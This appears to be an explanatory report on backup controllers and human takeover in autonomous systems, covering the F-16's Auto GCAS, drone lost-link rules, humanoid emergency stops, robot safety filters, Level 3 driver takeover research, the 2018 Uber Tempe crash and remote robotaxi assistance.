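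It is also hard to prove in advance that a backup works, and requiring such proof rules out many capable controllers. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The machine always holds a complete escape plan that has passed a check, and if the next plan fails its check, the machine follows the last one that passed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the same general idea. With this method, Mehmood and colleagues prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

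These checks still need an accurate description of the surroundings. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends Simplex to perception, where different algorithms or sensor types may be less likely to fail together. In the braking example, a second, simpler program might measure the gap directly from lidar without identifying the obstacle.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers how to use it to limit what an aircraft can do when it contains functions too complex to verify fully. As in Koopman's doer/checker pair, engineers can concentrate the most demanding checks on the simple parts, which here are the monitor, the switch and the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* presents this as one of two schools of thought. The other, which Mehmood and colleagues follow, relies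 on checked escape plans and needs no advance proof of the backup.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the same structure, with a human pilot as the high-performance controller, and is probably the clearest case of a machine backing up a person. A computer uses the aircraft's position and speed and a stored terrain map to continually predict the path of one escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g. When that path would barely clear the ground, the computer flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

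The height needed to pull out of a dive depends on speed and angle. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second follows an arc with a radius of roughly 1 kilometre during a 5 g pull-up, and loses about 140 metres of height. It loses another 100 metres for every second it spends rolling upright first. The pull-up corresponds to the braking distance in the car example, and the roll corresponds to the delay.

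Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened early would disrupt their work, and they might switch it off. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, lists several design rules for Auto GCAS, including that it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Waiting until the last moment avoids many nuisance activations, because a pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so by then. But it also leaves little margin for error in the map or the aircraft's estimated position. Pilots can also override the system, according to Defence Blog.

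Auto GCAS entered service in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two F-16 pilots within four months, and that two others died in separate crashes into the ground or sea that November and December, when the Air Force had only begun installing it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps as of an earlier date. Before the system entered service, an official quoted by DefenceTalk predicted that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life, so it has already saved more people than predicted.

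Some of these saves are hard to dispute. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who passed out from high g-forces before the system pulled the aircraft up. When a pilot is conscious, investigators have to judge whether the pilot would have recovered in time. The research laboratory also says that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of them, but the 98% figure refers to the system's capability, not a measured result. Neither organisation's tally includes unnecessary activations, so the system's benefits are much better documented than the nuisance it causes.

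Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than most backup controllers. The ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and the same manoeuvre works in nearly every case. Auto GCAS also shares few failures with the pilot, since g-forces that knock out a person do not affect the computer. A robotaxi's backup would need to track pedestrians, and might depend on the same cameras as the main system.

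### Drones that lose their radio link

When a drone loses its radio link, its motors and autopilot may be working perfectly, but its pilot can no longer act as a fallback. The drone has to follow a plan that someone chose before take-off. FAA's *Instructions for the Certificate of Waiver or Authorization*, guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, lists several possible plans. Some drones can also terminate the flight deliberately by cutting their motors, with or without a parachute. Each choice can go wrong:

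| Response | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Continue the flight | The route becomes unsafe and nobody can call the drone back |
| Hover or circle until the link returns | The battery runs down, or another aircraft approaches |
| Return to the launch site | The way back crosses people, obstacles or other aircraft |
| Land at a chosen waypoint | The drone cannot reach it, or someone is standing there |
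| Land immediately | There is a road, a crowd or water below |
| Terminate the flight | The drone or its wreckage hits someone |

The FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information* warns that returning to the launch site may take a drone over people and endanger other aircraft. The problem is worse if the pilot launched the drone from a vehicle that has since driven away. Terminating the flight makes sense mainly when a drone is about to leave its permitted area and nothing else will contain it.

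The FAA also asks applicants how many seconds of lost contact should trigger the plan. A short limit will cause unnecessary returns during brief dropouts, but a long one lets the drone fly farther unsupervised. At 20 metres per second, it travels 40 metres in 2 seconds and 1.2 kilometres in a minute. Applicants must describe a separate plan for navigation failure, because a drone that has lost its position may not find its way home. A jammer could cause both failures at once, leaving an immediate landing as one of the few options.

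Most American commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026), granted in June to the Californian company Flying Lion, requires, for example, that a drone that loses its link first follow a planned route to regain contact. If that fails, the drone must carry out the procedure the company described in its application.

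Other conditions address the weaknesses of returning home. The drone must not leave the approved area on its way back, and the company must keep bystanders out of the landing zone. Before flying, the pilot must check that the radio signal is strong enough along the whole route. One pilot may operate up to four drones if they follow pre-programmed routes and have separate control and radio systems that don't interfere with each other. The pilot may take manual control in abnormal situations, so a person remains a fallback while the link works.

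The FAA has proposed replacing most of these waivers with a general rule, Part 108. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would have to ensure adequate radio coverage, have procedures for lost communications and report any loss of control or contact. For larger or riskier operations, a "flight coordinator" would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary, but would not need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA as reasoning that the industry increasingly relies on technology instead of human intervention for safe flight.

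A drone flying home without a link must also avoid other aircraft by itself. The proposed technology would detect only aircraft that broadcast their position. In some areas, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones, which are small and hard for a pilot to see. Pilot associations, balloon operators and agricultural aviation groups objected to the proposed right-of-way rules, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FAA reopened public comments on this issue in January, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). On 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, the final rule was still under government review.

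### Emergency stops for robots that balance

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine:

- **Category 0:** cut the power to the motors immediately.
- **Category 1:** use the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut their power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0 suits a factory arm bolted to the floor, and it does not rely on software, which may be what has gone wrong.

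If the same button cuts the power to a standing humanoid robot, the robot falls. A rigid, uniform pole toppling from its base gives an upper-end estimate of the impact speed. The top of a pole of height L hits the ground at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, this is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. A real robot with limp joints would probably crumple and land more slowly, but a 60-kilogram machine could still badly injure someone beside it, and the person who pressed the button is the most likely to be within reach. Locking the joints would not help, because a rigid robot can still topple.

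For a category 1 stop, the robot could kneel or sit before cutting its power. This avoids a fall, but the balancing software and motors have to keep working for another second or two. It is also a poor response if the robot is crushing someone's hand, unless the arm lets go first. A robot in mid-stride may have to take another step before it can kneel, so the stop has its own recoverable set, the states from which it can be completed safely.

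A category 2 stop leaves the robot standing, but standing requires constant small corrections and sometimes a step, so a "stopped" robot may still move when someone is near it. An engineer could combine the categories by having the robot stop its task, kneel under power, and switch off only once it can no longer fall. The robot would still need a response to a failed motor or balance sensor, such as falling away from people or curling up to soften the impact.

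Existing standards give designers little help with these choices. IEEE's 2025 report on standards for humanoids found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without power. According to BSI's summary of the case for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not apply to factories.

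The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so experts are still reviewing the text, and further drafts and votes will follow. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a component maker that belongs to the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication in mid-2028. The standard applies only to industrial settings, so it would not cover a humanoid sold for home use, even though children and pets there may be less likely to keep their distance.

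### Safety filters for learned robots

Simplex switches from one controller to another, whereas a safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes its commands only as much as necessary. A filter suits a robot arm working among obstacles, because the robot would be useless if a backup took over completely every time the arm came near a cup. However, Jäger and colleagues point out that filters can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth between commands.

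Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that produces a number h from the robot's position. The number is positive in free space and zero at the surface of an obstacle. The filter allows only movements that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant that engineers choose. Suppose that h is simply the distance between the robot's hand and a wall, and α is 2 per second. At 20 centimetres, the hand may approach at up to 40 centimetres per second, and at 5 centimetres, at only 10. The limit falls to zero at the wall, so the hand never hits it. If the learned controller requests 50 centimetres per second at a distance of 20 centimetres, the filter reduces this to 40. For an arm with many joints, a computer finds the set of joint speeds closest to the requested ones that satisfies the rule at every point it checks.

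Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, applied a filter of this kind to π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls robots. Their filter protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with added obstacles, against the unfiltered model and their own re-run of an older filter, VLSA, which protects only the hand. Each method made 1,600 attempts:

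| | No filter | VLSA | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts without a collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Tasks completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Tasks completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks. The two were about equal at completing tasks safely. VLPSA would be the better choice near a person's face, but VLSA might be better in a warehouse full of cardboard boxes.

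Filtering can also stop the robot from finishing its work. On tasks that varied the target object, VLPSA reduced the completion rate from 49.5% to 39.0%, although safe completions rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. In some failures, the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the learned controller then tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. A filter can also push a robot into positions that were rare in its training. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this by training the robot on examples that complete the same task by different paths, so that it has more experience to draw on after an intervention.

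VLPSA's guarantee holds only if perception gives the system an outline of every obstacle that is at least as large as the obstacle itself. Even in simulation with noise-free sensor data, the arm hit obstacles the system had never observed. A held object could also slip far enough in the gripper to stick out beyond the volume the filter was protecting. When the researchers switched off protection for held objects, the share of attempts without a collision fell from 91.2% to 76.7%.

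Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm, using two lidars and two stereo cameras to build a 3D map of occupied space. The learned controller planned movements 10 times a second, while the filter adjusted them 150 times a second. The arm picked up a banana from a cluttered table without hitting anything, and in another trial it did so twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. These demonstrations included too few runs to estimate a failure rate. The filter would still fail to prevent a collision with a fast enough obstacle, either because the map lags or because the arm cannot move away in time.

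The real arm also has to be able to touch the banana, so an image-recognition program draws a box around it and the software clears that region from the map of obstacles. If the program mistook a hand for the banana, or a child's fingers strayed into the box, the filter might no longer protect them, even though it is mathematically sound.

Safe behaviour also requires more than avoiding contact. A filter based on geometry can keep an arm from hitting a laptop, but not from pouring water over it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions to enforce rules based on what the objects in a scene are, as well as on its geometry. Such a filter has to recognise the laptop and the water, so it depends more on learned perception than one that only detects obstacles.

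## Handing control to a person on board

A backup controller can take over almost instantly because it is already running. The person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car may be watching a film when the car signals them to take over. They then have to look up, put things down and work out what is happening while the car travels up to 36 metres per second.

### From the alert to steady control

Taking over involves several steps:

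1. The driver notices the alert and understands what it means.
2. The driver looks back at the road.
3. The driver's hands return to the wheel and feet to the pedals.
4. The driver works out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and why the car wants help.
5. The driver decides whether to brake, steer or simply carry on.
6. The driver acts, then brings the car under steady control.

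These steps overlap, and drivers often act before they have finished the fourth.

Most experiments measure takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and gives the usual criterion for such an input as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10%. Takeover time therefore doesn't measure whether the driver responded correctly.

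Drivers need longer to understand the traffic around them than to take over the controls. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed people traffic videos lasting up to 20 seconds and then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. People placed the cars more accurately as the videos got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. The average takeover time in experiments is under 3 seconds, so a typical driver starts steering or braking with an incomplete picture of the traffic. This matters more if the driver has to change lanes than if they only need to slow down in the same lane.

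Drivers take even longer to regain steady control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to prevent a collision. It also cites researchers who concluded that stabilising the car is almost impossible in some situations, and that the car should then stop by itself without requesting help.

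### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) describes in unusual detail how a takeover should work. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and ban pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour. The amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 and added rules for changing lanes.

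If a car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour keeps its speed after asking for help, and the driver never responds, the sequence looks like this:

| Time since the request | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car asks the driver to take over and turns off any film on its own screen | 0 m |
| 4 seconds | By now, the request must have become more insistent | 144 m |
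| 10 seconds | The car may begin its automatic stop | 361 m |
| 19 seconds | The car is stationary, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared | 524 m |

After requesting a takeover, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, but the road ahead may not stay clear for that long. For an event known in advance, such as its motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before reaching it. In this example, that is at least 524 metres before the exit.

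For an unexpected event, the car only has to request that the driver take over as soon as it detects the problem. If a truck has dropped its load 200 metres ahead, the car will get there in 5.5 seconds. It therefore has to keep driving during the request and avoid the obstacle itself, with an emergency manoeuvre if necessary. After a severe fault, it may begin its automatic stop immediately. Under these rules, a Level 3 driver is a fallback for problems that can wait a few seconds, and the car must handle the rest.

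The driver can end automated driving by steering, or by pressing a pedal while holding the wheel. Most people can do either within three seconds, long before they fully understand the traffic around them. The rules thus protect a slow driver better than a hasty one, who may switch off the system while it could still handle the situation.

### How quickly drivers respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. To find out what made drivers slower or faster, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment:

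| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Looking at something hands-free, such as a mounted screen | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
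| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal are less certain because each comes from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age. The large effect of a handheld device supports a ban on holding one when an urgent takeover is possible. Zhang and colleagues suggest a mounted display instead.

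Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time (first row of the table), perhaps because they check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel. A fast takeover can be a sign of danger, because people respond fastest when a crash is close and may brake or swerve too hard.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested unhurried takeovers, which should be more common in ordinary use. Twenty-six people in a simulator monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car asked them to drive. They took longer to respond than drivers in the urgent experiments, and reading made their responses slower and more variable. The test simulated driving at 70 miles per hour, according to *Over to You, Automation* (2017), from the journal's publisher, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.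 A car following the UN rules could have stopped before the slowest driver took over.

The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports researchers' advice that designers should consider the range of takeover times, not only the average. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues include, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, as a lognormal distribution does. If these drivers' times follow that distribution, about 42% would need longer than the average, about 8% would need more than the 7 seconds many experiments allow, and about 1% would need more than 10 seconds.

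If 100,000 cars each asked drivers like these to take over once a day, about 1,200 cars a day would begin an automatic stop, some of them in a live motorway lane.

Liang and colleagues found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. They propose adding a buffer to the time a particular driver is likely to need, because someone who has just touched the wheel still has to deal with the problem. In the studies they compared, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budget left another 6 seconds. In their account, drivers do worst when the budget is too short, but they also do somewhat worse when it is much too long, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss an early request as a false alarm.

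### Why laboratory times may mislead

Participants in these experiments know that something will happen. In the Delft simulator study *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each driver had a practice drive and then nine takeovers, each requested 30 to 60 seconds after the automation switched on. An owner whose car requests a takeover once a month gets much less practice. Some experiments also left drivers who never responded out of the average, which made the results look better than they were.

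Other biases work in the opposite direction. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may respond slowly because they cannot get hurt. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers that took about 1.1 seconds on average, though these drivers may have been trained staff who were expecting trouble. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their own results to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget. Crashes may depend on extremely slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, which are hard to infer from averages.

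Researchers have started to measure more than how quickly drivers take over. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) combined three levels of traffic with three distracting tasks, and scored each takeover on reaction time, the driver's own rating and objective quality. *Highly automated driving* looked at which drivers collided during a takeover. Good working memory was the best predictor of avoiding a crash, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. However, drivers who were better at suppressing automatic responses were more likely to crash. They may have hesitated when a quick reflex would have helped, but one experiment cannot establish this.

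### Long drives and sleeping drivers

A driver can become less alert without falling asleep. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), people sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving intended to induce passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from having too little to do. The study deliberately gave them nothing else to do, so the results may not apply to someone who is reading or watching a film. A film may slow the driver's first glance at the road but help keep the driver awake.

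Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied drivers who had slept. They asked 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before each test. In the evening, the participants lay back in a simulator for 20, 40 or 60 minutes while the car drove itself. Then an alarm went off, the seat rose, and they had up to 30 seconds to take over on a straight rural road with no other traffic.

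Drivers made more errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep than when they had been awake. The length of the nap mattered much less than its depth. Their brain activity still showed signs of sleep, but their hearts beat faster, which Tomzig and colleagues suggest was because the takeover was stressful. The drivers who made the most errors were not clearly the slowest to take over. Those who woke from the lightest stage were significantly slower, whereas the delay after deeper sleep was not statistically significant.

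Tomzig and colleagues conclude that a car should either avoid waking drivers from deeper sleep or give them enough time to recover. Under aviation guidelines, pilots should wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. In 2011, an Air Canada first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking, and passengers were injured in the incident that followed.

UN Regulation 157 does not allow for that much recovery time, so its rules are meant to keep the driver awake. The car must have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it gives a warning, and within 15 seconds it asks the driver to take over. Someone who dozes off just after passing the checks could therefore sleep for up to 30 seconds before the warning, another 15 before the request and 10 more before the car starts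 to stop. That is 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 kilometres per hour. The car drives itself throughout, so the more serious risk is that the alarm wakes the driver, who takes over while half asleep.

### Why people are poor supervisors

A driver supervising a Level 2 car may get hardly any warning before having to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations where their lane keeping failed. One warned the driver 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver could not have responded in time without noticing the drift before the warning.

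In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people do badly at monitoring automation and taking over when it fails. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and handle the rest. Operators get little practice, so their skills fade. When something goes wrong, they also lack the understanding of the situation that comes from having been in control. Better automation leaves them even less practice, so Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the most operator training. Car owners usually get no training after their original driving test.

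Watching for rare events is also tiring. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied this problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators missed targets late in their shifts. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. Within half an hour, they were missing noticeably more of the double jumps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

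Trust in the automation can make the problem worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked people to perform two flying tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed the same, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that people became worse at catching a rare failure as the automation became more reliable.

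Keeping drivers' eyes on the road may not be enough to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary object, which the automated car did not avoid. Twenty-one drivers hit the object even though they were looking at it. Many apparently expected the car to avoid it.

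Some evidence suggests that people can supervise automation well. Parasuraman and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which watching the gauges was the only task, and people caught failures well however reliable the automation was. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Fridman and colleagues at MIT examined thousands of occasions when Tesla owners took back control, many in tricky situations, and concluded that the drivers had stayed vigilant enough to do so. But those drivers knew that researchers were recording them and were using a system that often needed help. The study also covered only 21 cars, too few to show how often drivers miss a rare and dangerous failure.

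Better automation can make a car safer even if the driver becomes less vigilant. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 2% of them, one mistake goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles. If engineers make the software ten times as reliable but the driver now misses 10% of its mistakes, one goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles, so the car is twice as safe rather than ten times. It would be less safe than before only if the driver missed more than 20%.

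At an average of 25 miles per hour, the improved car would run for 400 hours between mistakes, so a supervisor might watch for ten working weeks without seeing anything go wrong.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour (70 kilometres per hour), with a safety driver whose job was to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds:

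| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was likely but held back its response |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took hold of the steering wheel |

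The car first detected the woman from about 110 metres away, and firm braking could have stopped it in a third of that distance. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. The software's designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's developers had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. They relied on the safety driver to respond during that second, but the car gave no alert until it was over. Even then, the software would not brake at full force if doing so could no longer prevent the crash.

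The safety driver was streaming a television programme on a phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Investigators found that the driver looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed.

Uber had removed two other protections. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. A few months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. That employee's main job had been to record data, but he or she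 might well have objected to the operator using a phone.

In terms of the joint-failure formula, the software and the driver both failed, and Uber had turned off Volvo's braking, the fallback least likely to fail with them. Volvo's braking did not depend on Uber's software or on a person paying attention. Uber also filmed its safety drivers but seldom checked the recordings, so it had little idea how often they were distracted. After the crash, it put a second employee back in the cars, left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay.

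### Who gets the blame

The Safety Board concluded that the safety driver's distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lack of oversight and the woman's decision to cross where she did. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

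In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident despite having had only limited control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, in which pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

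Tempe fits her description only partly. The safety driver could have braked at any time, had agreed to watch the road and was watching a screen instead. That is a more serious lapse than failing to understand confusing alarms. But Uber had designed a job in which such lapses were predictable, and it could have detected them. One can hold the driver responsible and still think the company deserved more blame than it received in court.

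At Level 3, this dispute shifts to the moments around the takeover. While the car is driving itself, its maker can accept responsibility, as Mercedes did for its system. Responsibility normally returns to the driver once they take the wheel, even though they may not yet understand the situation. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to record who was in control and when. The record can show that a driver took control two seconds before a crash, but a court would still have to decide whether that was enough time.

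### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Mercedes, the company most closely associated with Level 3, has given it up for now. Its Drive Pilot won German approval at the end of 2021 and reached Nevada and California in 2023. According to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, it worked only at up to 64 kilometres per hour, in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, and on roads that had been mapped in detail. Germany later allowed up to 95 kilometres per hour. The option cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States.

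Few drivers wanted to pay that much for help in traffic jams. Neither the S-Class that Mercedes launched in January 2026 nor the updated EQS offers Drive Pilot. Jörg Burzer, the company's chief technology officer, said that being first with a technology does not mean it meets customers' needs. BMW's traffic-jam system, which went on sale in Germany in 2024, had faced a similar restriction.

Mercedes is now concentrating on a more capable Level 2 system (some companies call it "Level 2++") that can drive from one address to another through city streets while the driver supervises. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* reports that selected owners in California will get it in December 2026 and the rest of the United States in spring 2027. Japanese carmakers plan to start selling similar cars in the 2027 financial year, according to Ziegler's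 *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++* (2026). Toyota's will let drivers take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads, according to News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028*.

In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models for trials on specified roads, a Changan limited to 50 kilometres per hour and an Arcfox limited to 80. More companies are now testing at higher speeds. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD already has several vehicles on the road. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, says Volkswagen has begun testing in Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027, the year China's national standard, GB 44721-2026, starts to apply. A test permit does not allow a company to sell the feature,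 so these plans may slip.

A system that works at 120 kilometres per hour would remove the main complaint about Drive Pilot, because drivers could use it for most of a long journey. It would also make a failed takeover more dangerous, because the car would travel twice as far as at 60 kilometres per hour in the time the driver has to take over, and would need four times the distance to brake.

### The case for skipping Level 3

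Waymo's predecessor at Google decided early on to stop working on features that required a person to take over, and to aim for a car that would never need one to. Around 2013, it had let employees use a motorway system that they were supposed to supervise. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had caught people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones while travelling at up to 56 miles per hour.

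Google's test supports this decision only indirectly, because its employees were supervising the equivalent of a Level 2 system. A napping driver would be a much smaller problem in a Level 3 car that follows the UN rules, because the car must handle emergencies, check that its driver is awake and stop if the driver doesn't respond.

But these requirements also weaken the business case for Level 3. The car needs much of a Level 4 car's backup steering, braking and computing to keep driving safely for ten seconds after a fault and then stop. The customer pays for that equipment but still has to stay awake in the driver's seat. The same equipment, with somewhat better software and a reliable way to get off the road, could let the customer sleep or the car travel empty.

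Mercedes plans to go from Level 2 straight to Level 4, and it is testing S-Class robotaxis in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese company Momenta. Burzer does not expect Level 4 cars to enter mass production until after 2030. Until then, Mercedes customers will supervise a car that makes few mistakes, without the ten-second warning that Level 3 would have given.

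## Help from a remote operator

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so anyone helping it must work from a desk, perhaps thousands of kilometres away. This remote operator sees the street only through the car's sensors and usually knows nothing about the situation until a request arrives. Most American companies let the operator advise the car but not drive it, while Tesla allows both.

### One request at Waymo

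As in the roadworks example, a Waymo car sends a question, an agent looks at the video and answers, and the car decides whether to use the answer. Ryan McNamara told Senator Markey in a February 2026 letter that the car sometimes requests help even when it could proceed without it. He also wrote that Waymo's system assigns each question to a free agent certified for that type of request, who then returns to the pool and may get the next request from any other car.

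The easiest requests to remote agents are to check whether the cabin is empty or clean, and harder ones are to find a way around an obstacle. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A team of senior agents in the United States handles crashes and conversations with the police.

McNamara cites a video in which an agent suggests a route to a car, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to ride into its path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the agent suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so.

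A car that asks a remote agent about cones may find its own way past them without an answer, but in some situations the car has to wait. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told California's utilities commission that cars asking about a dark traffic light wait until an agent responds, so those cars needed the agent's approval to move.

Other companies use the same basic loop with different limits. May Mobility's vehicles can propose a manoeuvre outside their pre-approved behaviour, which an agent can then approve. An agent at Motional might suggest two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. Motional says its cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they request help.

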